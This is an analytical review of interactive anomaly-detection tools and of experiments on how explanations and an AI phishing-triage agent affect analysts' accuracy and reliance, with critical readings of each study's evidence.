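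Team members use three of the six tags ("investigate", "postpone" and "do not investigate") to tell colleagues what to do next. They use the other three ("problem", "previously seen" and "normal") to record their conclusions, and only these tags go into retraining. The new model learns to flag events like those tagged "problem" or "previously seen" and to ignore events like those tagged "normal".

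MTV can also use the shape search to remove false positives without retraining. It deletes flagged events that have a similar shape to one the engineers have dismissed. This is risky if the reason for dismissing the event isn't visible in its shape. For example, an eclipse can produce an unusual but harmless pattern, and MTV would also delete a fault that produced the same pattern at another time.

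### What the satellite engineers found

Six experts from the satellite company tested MTV on 55 real signals covering five years. They had 24 hours to work through four cases, each with 4 to 12 signals. The detector flagged 146 events, and the experts added 45 more and wrote 411 comments. After the 24 hours, 21% of the events were still tagged "investigate" because the experts found them hard to explain.

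Liu and colleagues take the number of comments as a sign that experts can annotate efficiently, but a long discussion could equally mean that an event is confusing or that the display leaves out something important. Liu and colleagues also had no independent list of faults, so they couldn't calculate precision or recall, or check whether the 45 added events mattered.

*Sintel* reports a similar study with six experts and 16 signals. The experts considered 58 of the 110 tagged events normal and confirmed 11 as anomalies, while many of the rest needed further investigation. The detector had not flagged 27 of the 110. Some of these had an ordinary shape, but the experts wanted to record them anyway, as with a lunar eclipse. An event an expert adds is therefore not always a fault the detector missed.

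The engineers praised MTV. One said it saved "a huge amount of effort" in finding suspicious events, and another said that sharing notes gave them more confidence in their own. The same six engineers had met the designers once or twice a month for three years and had helped choose the tags. This probably made the system more useful to them, but it also makes their approval weaker evidence that other engineers would like it.

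The case studies showed that many flagged events came from missing data, as in the temperature example. Liu and colleagues plan to show gaps on the charts and let users decide whether to flag them. This could remove these false positives without anyone having to label each one.

A second study tested whether people outside the satellite company could use MTV. Twenty-five volunteers, eight of whom had stock market experience, annotated unusual movements in share prices. Two people with more than three years of market experience judged 61 of the 65 tags and 117 of the 128 comments to be valid. They checked whether each annotation made sense, which is a lower standard than whether it was correct, because a news report from the same week can seem to explain almost any price movement.

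The volunteers gave MTV an average of 4.16 out of 5 for effectiveness at detecting and investigating anomalies. But the study didn't compare them with people using ordinary charts, so the rating doesn't show whether MTV helped them find more anomalies.

Both papers tested whether feedback improves detection, but with a simulated analyst and public data. The analyst labelled two events at a time until it had covered all 70 in the training data, and another 32 were kept for testing. At first, the model trained on these labels had a lower F1 score than the unsupervised detectors. It overtook them once it had enough labels, although some labels made no difference. A satellite team wouldn't know when the model had enough labels, so *Sintel* recommends running both kinds of model together.

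The simulated analyst also resolved every event, whereas the real engineers left a fifth of theirs unresolved. This test used none of the engineers' tags, so the measured gain and the engineers' praise concern different parts of the system.

### Explaining groups of anomalies

The satellite engineers wanted to know what each event was. Montambault and colleagues interviewed six analysts, five at a car insurance company and one in health care, whose managers had little use for single anomalies and wanted a pattern they could act on. The analysts spent a lot of time grouping anomalies by trial and error.

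PIXAL takes the anomaly scores from any detector and searches for readable conditions that pick out high-scoring rows. It starts with simple conditions, such as one state or one range of dates, and combines them as long as the evidence gets stronger. It measures the evidence with a Bayes factor:

K = probability of the data if the group's scores differ from the rest / probability of the data if they don't

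By convention, a K above 10 is strong evidence and a K above 100 is decisive. These thresholds are probably too lenient here, because PIXAL tries many conditions and then reports K for the best ones on the same data, so some groups will score well by luck.

The demonstration used a modified set of sample sales records. An isolation forest had scored each sale by its quantity, price and cost. The three groups with the strongest evidence were tables, machines and copiers, which stood out only because they are expensive. An analyst would recognize these as outliers of no interest. The fourth group was more useful. It covered sales to consumers and home offices in New York, Massachusetts and New Hampshire from November 2016 to January 2017.

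The analyst can edit a condition and immediately see how the distribution of scores changes, or compare a group with all other records. PIXAL also lists features that correlate with the scores. For the winter group, it showed low sales, high precipitation and low temperatures, which suggested that storms had kept customers from buying. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the correlation doesn't confirm it, since sales could have fallen for another reason that winter.

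Nothing the analyst learns goes back to the detector, so if the analyst dismisses the copiers, the detector will still give similar copiers high scores next month. One analyst in the evaluation wanted detection built into PIXAL so that they could move back and forth between the two steps.

Three professional analysts evaluated PIXAL, including one from the first interviews. Each spent an hour on a video call in which the researchers demonstrated the system on the sales example. The analysts could ask questions and suggest what to look at next. All three said that PIXAL would help them in their jobs, but the study didn't measure whether they reached correct explanations or worked faster.

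Approval from all three participants is weak evidence that the tool is useful. Even if a third of analysts would find it useless, three picked at random would all approve about 30% of the time. One participant also expected people to trust the system more the more they could interact with it, but that trust could grow even if the groups were meaningless.

Analysts disliked an earlier prototype by Montambault and colleagues that let them steer the search as it ran, by suggesting features to include and stopping lines of search that looked unpromising. Steering made the program much faster, but analysts often didn't know which features to choose, and the pressure to decide immediately led to some rushed and incorrect choices. Some analysts steered the search towards a cause they already suspected. Montambault and colleagues therefore dropped live steering and now run the search before the analyst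 starts. They don't report how often these problems occurred.

### Turning a discovery into a rule

Unlike PIXAL, ALARM turns the analyst's conditions into rules that catch later frauds. It groups anomalies that stand out for similar reasons and suggests up to three rules for a group. The analyst can revise a suggested rule with sliders and menus or write one from scratch, and can see how many anomalies the rule covers and how many other items it would flag. The finished rule goes into the bank's rule database.

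Ding and colleagues tested ALARM with three fraud analysts from Capital One. One data set held 374 real card payments to a single vendor, 82 of them fraudulent or attempted fraud. The bank already had a rule for this fraud, and each analyst wrote a new one with ALARM. The counts below follow from the published percentages. (Ding and colleagues report "purity", which their text defines differently but which matches precision in nearly all their results.)

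| Rule | Frauds caught, of 82 | Legitimate payments flagged, of 292 | Time to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 72 | 19 | about 10–30 minutes |
| Analyst 1 | 74 | about 19 | 3 min 24 s |
| Analyst 2 | 78 | 62 | 6 min 15 s |
| Analyst 3 | 78 | 25 | 7 min 1 s |

These rules are good, given that they took only a few minutes to make. Analyst 2's rule caught six more frauds than the existing rule but more than tripled the number of false positives. Analyst 3's rule caught as many frauds as Analyst 2's with far fewer false positives. When the analysts instead used ALARM to improve the existing rule, the changes were small. Analyst 3's version caught three more frauds without adding false positives, Analyst 2's removed two false positives, and Analyst 1's removed three false positives but missed three more frauds.

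The analysts wrote and scored their rules on the same 374 payments, and could see the results as they moved the sliders. A rule can fit the quirks of such a small sample and do worse on next month's payments.

The sample also came from a period of heavy attack, when more than a fifth of the payments were fraudulent. If fraud at this vendor fell to 1 payment in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the existing rule's precision would drop from 79% to about 1%.

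The other data set contained artificial anomalies based on Czech bank records. The analysts wrote rules for it both with ALARM and with their own tools, mostly Excel. Ding and colleagues report an average of about 8 minutes with the analysts' own tools and 6 with ALARM. But the 8-minute average seems to include one analyst's second rule. Counting only first rules gives 6 minutes 55 seconds against 6 minutes 35 seconds, a difference of only 20 seconds.

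Two analysts were much faster with ALARM, while the third took 14 minutes instead of five and a half. All three had first used their own tools on the same group of anomalies, so they already knew something about the data when they opened ALARM, which would tend to make it look faster than it is. The analysts' rules were no better with ALARM. Each analyst's first rule covered 56% of the group with ALARM, while with their own tools two analysts covered 56% and one covered 78%, in every case without false positives.

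In a third task, the analysts wrote rules without suggestions. One stopped at a rule that covered 71% of the anomalies with a precision of only 5.5%, reasoning that this was acceptable if there were few extra items to check. The other two kept working until more than half of the flagged items were anomalies. The best rule therefore depends on how many items the analysts can review, and a system that chose a rule automatically would need that number as an input.

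### Re-ranking suspicious shipments

TimberSleuth lets analysts label suspicious import records without writing rules. Each record lists details such as the shipper, buyer, product code and ports. The detector looks for combinations that rarely occur together and passes on the 5,000 most unusual records. The analyst opens one, looks at charts of related trade, and marks it as suspicious or not. The analyst also ticks the pairs of details that make it suspicious, such as a certain shipper with a certain product.

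Datta and colleagues chose pairs because a blacklist of companies is easy to evade. If a sister company ships the same product, its name won't be on the list. Their second model scores a record by

score = 0.1 × (number of its companies already flagged) + Σ wᵢⱼ·gᵢⱼ

Here gᵢⱼ is a list of numbers describing the pair formed by the record's details i and j, such as its shipper and product, and wᵢⱼ holds the weights for that type of pair. Companies with similar trading patterns have similar numbers. When the analyst confirms a record, the model changes only the weights for the pairs that the analyst ticked, so records with similar pairs move up the list. When the analyst rejects a record, the model slightly lowers the contribution of all the record's pairs. The original detector and its initial scores do not change.

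The researchers tested the model on real import records with artificial anomalies, which they made by changing two or three details at random. They labelled a quarter of the anomalies as relevant, and a simulated analyst reviewed 25 records per round. Without feedback, about 25% of the top 25 records would be relevant. With feedback, the model did clearly better than that and better than ordinary classifiers on all four data sets.

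The gain in precision was measured on a test that suited the method. The relevant anomalies shared patterns by design, so finding one helped to find others, but smugglers may not follow such consistent patterns. The share of relevant records, a quarter, was also very high. The advantage over ordinary classifiers may partly come from the extra information in the ticked pairs.

Datta and colleagues also checked the suggested pairs, counting a pair as correct if it included at least one altered detail. Between 62% and 72% of the top five suggestions were correct. Much of this could be due to chance, because a random pair from a record with eight details would be correct 46% of the time if two were altered and 64% if three were.

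Three experts from a conservation organization advised on the design throughout the project. The customs analysts who would use TimberSleuth took no part because they were too busy and the secrecy of their work effectively barred them from talking to the researchers. This is a serious gap because the method relies on analysts being able to identify which pair of details is suspicious.

### Adjusting several detectors at once

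On the loom, analysts can change how much each of the four detectors contributes to the combined score, or leave one out. The system also learns rules that approximate the combined score from the original electrical measurements. Experts can keep, edit or delete these rules, then use the resulting set to detect anomalies.

Risca and colleagues report results for the edited rules but not for any manual changes to the weights. The rise in AUROC described earlier came from automatic steps before the edits, so it doesn't measure their effect. Both of the experts' rules, one for a voltage drop and one for a distorted current, require a current above its 99.5th percentile.

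The third fault is the best evidence that the experts' edits helped. About 46% of that episode matched the rule for a distorted current, which they had added after the second fault. Their correction carried over to a new fault, which is more than the other case studies show, but this happened only once. Risca and colleagues also don't report how many ordinary events the rules flagged. If the limit on the current applies to the whole stream of 260,000 events, the rules can flag at most about 1,300.

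The number of faults limits any conclusion about recall. Even a system that found three out of three faults could have a true recall as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 260,000 events don't narrow this uncertainty, because nearly all of them are ordinary.

### Usability and detection

These case studies are good evidence about which functions analysts need. Shi and colleagues divide the functions of interfaces like these into monitoring, exploring, finding patterns, saving findings and refining results, and participants in the case studies had requests in nearly all of these areas. The fraud analysts wanted rules with "or" and the ability to split or merge groups of anomalies. MTV's users wanted to merge neighbouring events and to refer to one event in a comment on another. Participants liked simple charts, but the fraud analysts found ALARM's more elaborate plots too complex.

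The studies also show that professionals can complete the work. Satellite engineers can settle most events together within a day, and fraud analysts can write a usable rule in minutes after a short introduction. These findings can help a team choosing a system decide whether to pay for a larger trial.

These case studies can't show that the interfaces improved detection. In the tests of Sintel and TimberSleuth that measured a gain from feedback, a program supplied the labels. When people used MTV and PIXAL, the researchers didn't measure detection. In ALARM's evaluation, analysts wrote rules, but the researchers scored the rules on the same data the analysts had used to write them.

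To attribute a gain to the interface, researchers would need to have analysts work on comparable data with and without it, in random order, and then check their decisions against known anomalies that the analysts had not seen before. Controlled tests have done this for one part of the interface, the explanation of why an item was flagged.

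## Experiments on explanations of flagged anomalies

Suppose that a detector monitoring taxi journeys in New York flags a Thursday evening. It can explain the flag in at least three ways.

| Form of explanation | What the analyst sees |
|---|---|
| Ranked features | The number of trips contributed most to the anomaly score, then the size of tips, then the length of trips |
| Counterfactual | The evening would have looked normal with 14,000 trips instead of 6,000, and tips of 11% instead of 15% |
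| Added context | Charts of the previous three weeks, or messages that people posted about the traffic that evening |

With any of these explanations, the analyst still has to work out whether the cause was a snowstorm or a public holiday. A ranked list mainly helps people who already know the normal values, while a counterfactual provides those values. Context takes longer to read, but it can include facts the detector never used.

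Flagged images can be explained in similar ways. A heatmap colours the areas that raised the score, much as a ranked list picks out features. In *Towards an Explainable Threat Detection Tool*, Smith-Renner, Rua and Colony (2019) proposed that a military surveillance system show the most similar normal scene next to the flagged one, which works like a counterfactual. They outlined a user study but had not yet run it. Among other tools, PIXAL explains whole groups of anomalies, and the agent in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) gives a verdict with a short written justification.

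### Revealing one feature at a time

In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a way to measure the quality of a ranked list of features. The program reveals a flagged item's features to the analyst one at a time until the analyst is confident that the item is an anomaly of interest. The fewer features this takes, the better the explanation.

Their preferred method starts with the feature whose value is rarest. At each later step it adds the feature that makes the whole combination rarest:

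next feature = the j that minimises f(features shown so far, x_j)

Here f is the detector's estimate of how common a combination of values is.

To test this on a large scale, they built a simulated analyst. For each possible set of features, they trained a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) on the correct labels. Each forest uses only those features to estimate the probability that an item is normal. The simulated analyst recognises an anomaly once this probability falls to a threshold or below it. The final measure is the number of features needed, averaged over thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For example, if the probability is 0.60 after one feature, 0.25 after two and 0.08 after three, the numbers needed are 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.7.

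The researchers used more than 10,000 test sets built from seven datasets. On all seven, their method needed fewer features than a random order did, and on four it came close to the best possible result. On a network attack dataset with 45 features, the simulated analyst needed about one on average.

These results depend on assumptions about people. The measure treats every extra feature as extra work, although one obscure measurement may take longer to understand than three familiar ones. The simulated analyst has also learned from correct labels what the anomalies look like, while a person may never have seen that kind of attack.

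A more serious problem is that the researchers scored explanations only on true anomalies, so an order of features that quickly makes any item look suspicious would score well. In many settings most alerts are false, and analysts also need help dismissing ordinary items. The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not provide this help.

### Counterfactuals in taxi data

Schemmer, Holstein and colleagues at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology tested counterfactual explanations on people in *Towards Meaningful Anomaly Detection* (2023). They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and tries to reconstruct it, on taxi journeys from 2016. The network reconstructs familiar patterns well, so a large error marks an outlier. They ran it on data from 2018 and picked eight of the periods it flagged: four with extreme weather, three on public holidays and one with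 another cause.

Participants decided whether each flagged period was an extreme weather event. Everyone saw charts of that period and the previous three weeks. Half also saw a second line on some charts, showing the values that would have made the period look normal. The program changed only 3.2 features on average to produce these values, so the lines also showed participants which charts to look at.

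All participants first learned what to look for, such as fewer and shorter taxi trips but more generous tips during a storm. The researchers added this training after five machine-learning experts tried an early version and found that the gap between the lines did not give them enough information.

| | Without counterfactuals | With counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.1% | 70.2% |
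| Time per event | 30.9 s | 25.9 s |
| Cognitive load (mental effort caused by the display) | 3.21 | 3.82 |

The gain in accuracy, about 5.6 correct answers out of eight instead of 4.4, was statistically significant (p = 0.021). The differences in time and cognitive load were not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that counterfactuals make the work faster or easier.

The researchers recruited 66 people and analysed data from 43, although the paper's introduction gives the number of participants as 64. They excluded four people who rushed through the task, 17 who failed questions about the instructions, and two outliers. Both outliers were in the group with counterfactuals, and the researchers did not report which measure made them outliers. If both had answered only a quarter of the questions correctly, including them would have lowered that group's accuracy from 70.2% to about 66%.

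The group without counterfactuals did little better than guessing, which would give 50%. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that expected values help people who are struggling with a task. Highlighting the same three or four charts without the values might have helped as much, so the experiment doesn't show that people needed the values themselves.

### Adding and removing context

More context can slow people down. In *Getting the Message?*, Schaffer, Höllerer and colleagues (2015) gave 197 online workers 15 minutes to find road blockages, including events such as protests, burst pipes and football games, in 22,580 Twitter posts about traffic around San Francisco. The Clarisense detector searched for pairs of keywords that were unusual for the time and produced a ranked list of reports. Each participant used one of four interfaces.

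| Interface | Events found, of 22 | Precision of the evidence submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 2.77 | 14% |
| Detector's reports only | 8.23 | 60% |
| Reports and posts | 6.44 | 44% |
| Reports, posts and an explanation | 5.85 | 50% |

The explanation showed the keywords and time periods behind each report. Participants with the reports alone found three times as many events as those with only the posts. Those given the posts as well as the reports, with or without the explanation, found about a quarter fewer events than those with the reports alone, probably because they spent part of their 15 minutes searching on their own.

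Those searches did find events that the detector had missed or scored low. People who saw only the detector's reports found 63% fewer of these ten events than people who could read the posts. With context, participants therefore missed some of the easy discoveries but had a chance to correct the detector's false negatives.

The explanation may also have helped people understand the data as a whole. Participants who had the explanation later estimated how many planned public events had blocked traffic with 75% less error than those who had the reports alone. This result was only just significant (p = 0.046). Public events were one of four categories that Schaffer and colleagues examined, and the improvement across all four was not significant. Participants with the explanation were also 27% less confident and enjoyed the task 29% less than those with the reports alone.

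These comparisons have two weaknesses. Of the 563 people who completed the first questionnaire, only 197 finished the study, and the more complicated interfaces may have driven away different kinds of people than the simple one did. The list of 22 events came from participants' own findings, so it leaves out any event that everyone missed.

*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that tries to avoid overloading analysts with context by choosing what to show them. The researchers grouped the features of a network event into categories such as packet counts and payload information. The program learns from past investigations which categories were useful for which kinds of alert. Programs carried out these past investigations too, because the researchers had no suitable records from real analysts.

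They then tested ContextBuddy on 13 people, only one of whom had used an intrusion detection system before. Each person classified four alerts in each of three conditions: with all the features, with only those ContextBuddy suggested, and with the suggestions plus the option to request more.

| | All features | Suggested features | Suggestions plus requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
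| Time per alert | 187 s | 142 s | 183 s |
| Confidence | 79.9% | 84.6% | 79.6% |

The paper reports a 21.1% gain in accuracy and a 24% reduction in time. The accuracy gain is in percentage points and equals a relative gain of 32%. The time reduction is relative, from 187 seconds to 142.

Participants got 45 of 52 answers right with the suggestions and 34 without. Seven of the 11 extra correct answers came from one kind of alert, harmless events that a classifier had mistaken for attacks. None of the 13 participants recognised these when shown all the features, but seven did when shown the suggested ones. Each person judged only one such alert per condition, and the alerts differed between conditions, so the gain could partly come from an easier example.

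Participants reported using explanations about equally in all three conditions, so the benefit probably came from seeing fewer features. The benefit disappeared when participants could request more, but that condition always came last, so tiredness may have contributed. Participants trusted the explanations slightly less with the suggestions than without them (4.95 against 5.23), even though their decisions were better.

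### Experiments with professionals

The best evidence that explanations help professionals comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), 48 workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects. Every worker saw a detector's quality score and a picture of a faultless board for comparison. Half also saw a heatmap of the suspected defect.

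| | Score only | Score and heatmap | Detector alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Recall | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of defective boards and the share of good boards that people judged correctly. It was 7.7 points higher among workers who saw the heatmap, and they were no slower. The heatmap is the likely cause, because both groups saw the same scores and the researchers assigned workers at random. But the group with heatmaps was barely more accurate than the detector alone, so the heatmap helped mostly by keeping workers from making the detector's results worse.

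In a similar experiment, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in X-rays. The gain was smaller, with balanced accuracy rising from 79.1% to 83.8%. Recall was 90.4% in both groups, so the heatmaps reduced false positives but did not help radiologists find more lesions.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) reports another experiment, in which explanations did not make fraud analysts more accurate. Three professionals reviewed real online purchases that a fraud model was unsure about. The researchers tested seven displays with 500 purchases each. Three displays used common methods of ranking the features behind the fraud score, while two controls showed features picked at random or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in a timestamp.

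| Display | Accuracy | Recall | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 s |
| Details and fraud score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 s |
| With a real explanation (three methods) | 80.9–83.2% | 38.4–40.5% | 58–67 s |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 s |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 s |

(The times include a ten-minute allowance for each case that an analyst passed to a senior colleague.)

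The fraud score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations made them slower again, with no significant change in accuracy or in the money lost to wrong decisions. Recall was about ten points lower with explanations, meaning analysts missed roughly eight more of the 75 or so frauds in each set. That difference wasn't significant either, but it would matter if it were real. Analysts were also sure of more of their decisions with real explanations (27% to 36%) than with the score alone (24%).

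The same three analysts took part in an earlier experiment by Jesus and colleagues, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), which did find that explanations improved accuracy. In that experiment, half of the purchases were fraudulent, while Amarasinghe and colleagues kept the real rate of 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues also used more purchases and let analysts pass on doubtful cases. Their result is more relevant to daily work, but it isn't conclusive. They showed the displays one after another, so practice or boredom could have hidden a small benefit, and three analysts are too few to represent the profession.

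Some forms of explanation may suit professionals better than a ranked list of features. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, tested four forms on 12 security analysts and 12 students, who each judged 16 simulated alerts. Accuracy was 65% with the program's confidence, 71% with a written reason, 78% with a counterfactual and 82% with confidence plus an optional written reason. The last two did not differ significantly, and counterfactuals required the most mental effort.

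The study can't show whether any of these explanations is better than none, because participants always had one. Rajhans also doesn't report how often the program's recommendations were right. If they were nearly always right, the most persuasive explanation would produce the highest accuracy, whether or not it helped participants reason. The paper doesn't give separate accuracy figures for analysts and students.

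Other studies of professionals measure only opinions. *Knowledge-Integrated Representation Learning for Crypto Anomaly Detection under Extreme Label Scarcity* (2026) describes a survey in which 24 cryptocurrency specialists rated two explanations on qualities such as clarity and trust. Such ratings are weak evidence of better decisions, since the fraud analysts' confidence rose without any gain in accuracy.

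Schemmer and colleagues argue that if explanations help lay people, they could help experts even more. The only direct comparison among these studies gives this some support. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit board task with online workers, heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, slightly less than for the factory workers.

But a heatmap shows people where to look in a picture, and anyone can then compare that spot with a good board. Fraud analysts already know which details to check, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the model picks up the same signals they do. Research on visual cues also suggests that skilled people can gain less from them. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023) cites studies in which cues gave the most help to less experienced airport screeners and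 made the best mammogram readers worse.

Experiments with lay participants can therefore test whether people understand a display, but the size of the participants' gains does not reliably predict how much professionals would gain. Without help, the taxi participants were close to guessing, while an engineer who knows a machine well would not be. Also, half of the events they were shown were of interest, a far higher share than most analysts see.

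### Wrong explanations

Müller and colleagues used pictures of chocolate bars to test what happens when an explanation is wrong, which none of the three experiments with lay participants on taxi data, traffic and network alerts set out to do. Thirty volunteers inspected moulds of 81 bars after seeing a simulated detector's verdict. In half of the trials with a detector, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the verdict was "faulty".

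Overall, the boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% and the average decision time from 1.9 to 1.6 seconds. But in a tenth of the trials, the verdict was correct and the box was on the wrong bar. In these trials, people missed the real fault more often than when they saw the same verdict without a box. Eye tracking showed that they spent less time searching the rest of the mould. They could have got these trials right by believing the verdict, so the wrong explanation led them to reject a correct alert.

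The overall benefit therefore depends on how often the boxes are in the right place and on what share of the items are faulty. Two thirds of these moulds had a fault, far more than a real factory could tolerate.

People may not notice that an explanation has misled them. In *Explainable Visual Anomaly Detection via Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), 32 participants judged whether three systems had classified pictures of products correctly. In 3.1% to 18.4% of responses, depending on the system, participants rated the explanation as helpful but got the answer wrong. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so some of these participants might have made the same mistake anyway.

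Wrong explanations can also leave people worse at a task after they stop using the system, as in an experiment on recognising architectural styles reviewed in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026). In another experiment, on identifying birds, wrong explanations harmed non-experts most.

Professionals may be harder to mislead, but the evidence is thin. The fraud analysts rated the random and irrelevant explanations poorly, and their accuracy hardly changed. In the Siemens factory, workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the detector's mistakes, while those without overruled 86.4%. Radiologists, however, overruled fewer mistakes with heatmaps (50.8%) than without (57.7%). This may be because a worker can check a highlighted component against the picture of a good board, while a highlighted shadow on a lung may look convincing even when it is harmless. Judging from the published accuracy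 figures, the detector made only five mistakes in each experiment, so a few unusual pictures could account for either result.

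## Randomised experiments on accuracy and reliance

To measure how much a detector's correct verdicts help analysts and its wrong ones mislead them, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the detector, and plant some wrong verdicts among the right ones. One such experiment tested software that sorts suspicious emails, a task close to analysts' daily work.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

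Many companies ask staff to report suspected phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Most reported emails are harmless, and security analysts have to pick out the attacks. Microsoft sells an AI agent that sorts the reports first. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, James Bono of Microsoft tested the agent with 167 security analysts from outside the company.

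Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of them malicious. The agent judged all 93 correctly, so to study how analysts respond to its mistakes, Bono made copies with wrong verdicts. In these, the agent appeared to judge ten malicious emails harmless and five harmless ones malicious, each with a plausible justification.

Every analyst judged 25 emails, drawn at random in these proportions:

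| Agent's verdict | Malicious emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious" | 4 | 1 (planted error) |
| "Not malicious" | 1 (planted error) | 19 |

The agent's precision and recall were therefore both 0.80 in every queue, close to what Microsoft measures on large samples. Bono assigned the analysts to three groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about an agent.
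- The blind group (59) saw the five emails that the agent called malicious first, but didn't know why they came first.
- The aware group (56) saw the same order, along with the agent's verdicts and justifications. Bono also told them that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one.

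All three groups judged all 25 emails. But in the product, the agent closes the emails it considers harmless, and analysts review only the rest. To estimate how well this works, Bono combined the aware group's decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the others.

By this calculation, F1 was 0.93 with the agent and 0.53 for the control group, and analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Bono attributes about 83% of the gain in speed to filtering the queue and 17% to the verdicts and justifications. Filtering's larger share makes sense because only 12% of the reported emails were attacks, and a perfect filter would remove all the others.

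Those figures assume that the agent is always right, as it was on the 93 emails. But an agent that finds 11 out of 11 attacks could have a true recall as low as 76%, at the 95% confidence level. With the agent's precision and recall set to 0.80, F1 was 0.77 and analysts found 5.0 times as many attacks per minute, or 3.1 times as many if a fifth of the emails were malicious. These lower figures are probably a better guide to everyday use.

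Bono's employer sells the agent, so an independent replication would be valuable. Random assignment and planted errors still make this experiment much better evidence than the case studies. The published figures are also detailed enough to test some of Bono's conclusions.

### The agent without the analysts

The paper's main comparison is between analysts with the agent and analysts without it. The agent alone did better than either.

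| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Agent alone, on the 93 emails | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agent and analysts, on the 93 emails | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Agent alone, set to 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Agent and analysts, agent set to 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails, so any change the analysts made to its verdicts could only reduce accuracy. They dismissed 12% of the attacks it had found.

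With the agent set to 0.80, the analysts rejected 46% of its false alarms but confirmed only 88% of the real attacks it flagged. Under the two-stage formula, recall is then 0.80 × 0.88 = 0.70, lower than the agent's own recall of 0.80.

For every 25 emails, the analysts' review removed 0.46 false alarms but also dismissed 0.48 real attacks. Even without counting the analysts' time, the review was therefore worth doing only if a false alarm did at least as much harm as a missed attack. The trial's scoring treated a missed attack as four times as bad as a false alarm. Out of 40 points per queue, the agent alone would score 35.0, the agent with analysts reviewing its flags 33.5, and the analysts alone 29.3.

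This doesn't mean that a security team should act on the agent's verdicts without review. The analysts were outsiders who judged Microsoft employees' emails from screenshots and text files, so they lacked knowledge of the company, which is a main reason for involving a person. An analyst who knows the company's suppliers might reject more false alarms and dismiss fewer attacks. But the trial gives no evidence that its analysts improved on the agent.

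### When analysts followed the agent

The planted errors show how the agent's verdicts changed analysts' decisions. The table gives the share of emails on which each group's answer matched the agent's verdict. The control group never saw the verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | 88% | 82% |
| "Malicious", wrong | 54% | 48% |
| "Not malicious", correct | 86% | 65% |
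| "Not malicious", wrong | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows a clear case of automation bias. Analysts missed 17% of these attacks on their own and 46% when the agent had labelled them harmless. The verdicts also had a benefit, since the aware group flagged far fewer harmless emails as attacks.

Bono concludes that analysts didn't simply accept the "malicious" verdicts. They agreed with them only slightly more often than the control group did, and the differences weren't significant. They also spent about 53% more time on each malicious email, roughly 2.8 minutes instead of 1.9. (The paper gives these times in seconds, but they fit the published totals only as minutes.) The conclusion is reasonable, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm. The verdict could have made analysts up to about 25 percentage points more likely to accept a false alarm without the trial detecting it.

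Research on alarms distinguishes compliance, which means acting on an alarm, from reliance. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* defines reliance more narrowly than this report does, as accepting the absence of an alarm as a sign that all is well. The phishing agent had little measurable effect on compliance and a large effect on whether analysts accepted an all-clear.

Part of that effect could come from the order of the emails. The aware group reached the missed attack late, among 20 emails that were nearly all harmless, so they may have been tired or no longer expecting an attack. The blind group worked in the same order without seeing verdicts. Its miss rate would help show how much of the effect came from the order, but Bono doesn't report it.

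The planted misses were also attacks that the agent had actually recognised. Attacks that really fool the agent may be harder for people to spot too, so both miss rates could be higher in real work.

### Whether to skip the "harmless" emails

Bono argues that analysts shouldn't review emails the agent considers harmless, because the reviews take a lot of time and add little protection, since analysts mostly agree with the agent. The trial's figures support the point about time but not the one about protection.

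Suppose that staff report 1,000 emails, 118 of them malicious, and that the agent's precision and recall are 0.80.

| | Flagged emails | Emails the agent would close |
|---|---|---|
| Number of emails | 118 | 882 |
| Attacks among them | 94 | 24 |
| Time to review them | about 5 hours | about 27 hours |
| Attacks the analysts catch | 83 | 13 |
| Harmless emails wrongly called malicious | 13 | 120 |

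Reviewing the flagged emails takes less than four minutes per attack caught, while reviewing the others takes about two hours. Reviewing the unflagged emails would catch more than half of the attacks the agent missed and raise recall from 0.70 to 0.81. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much damage a successful phishing email would do.

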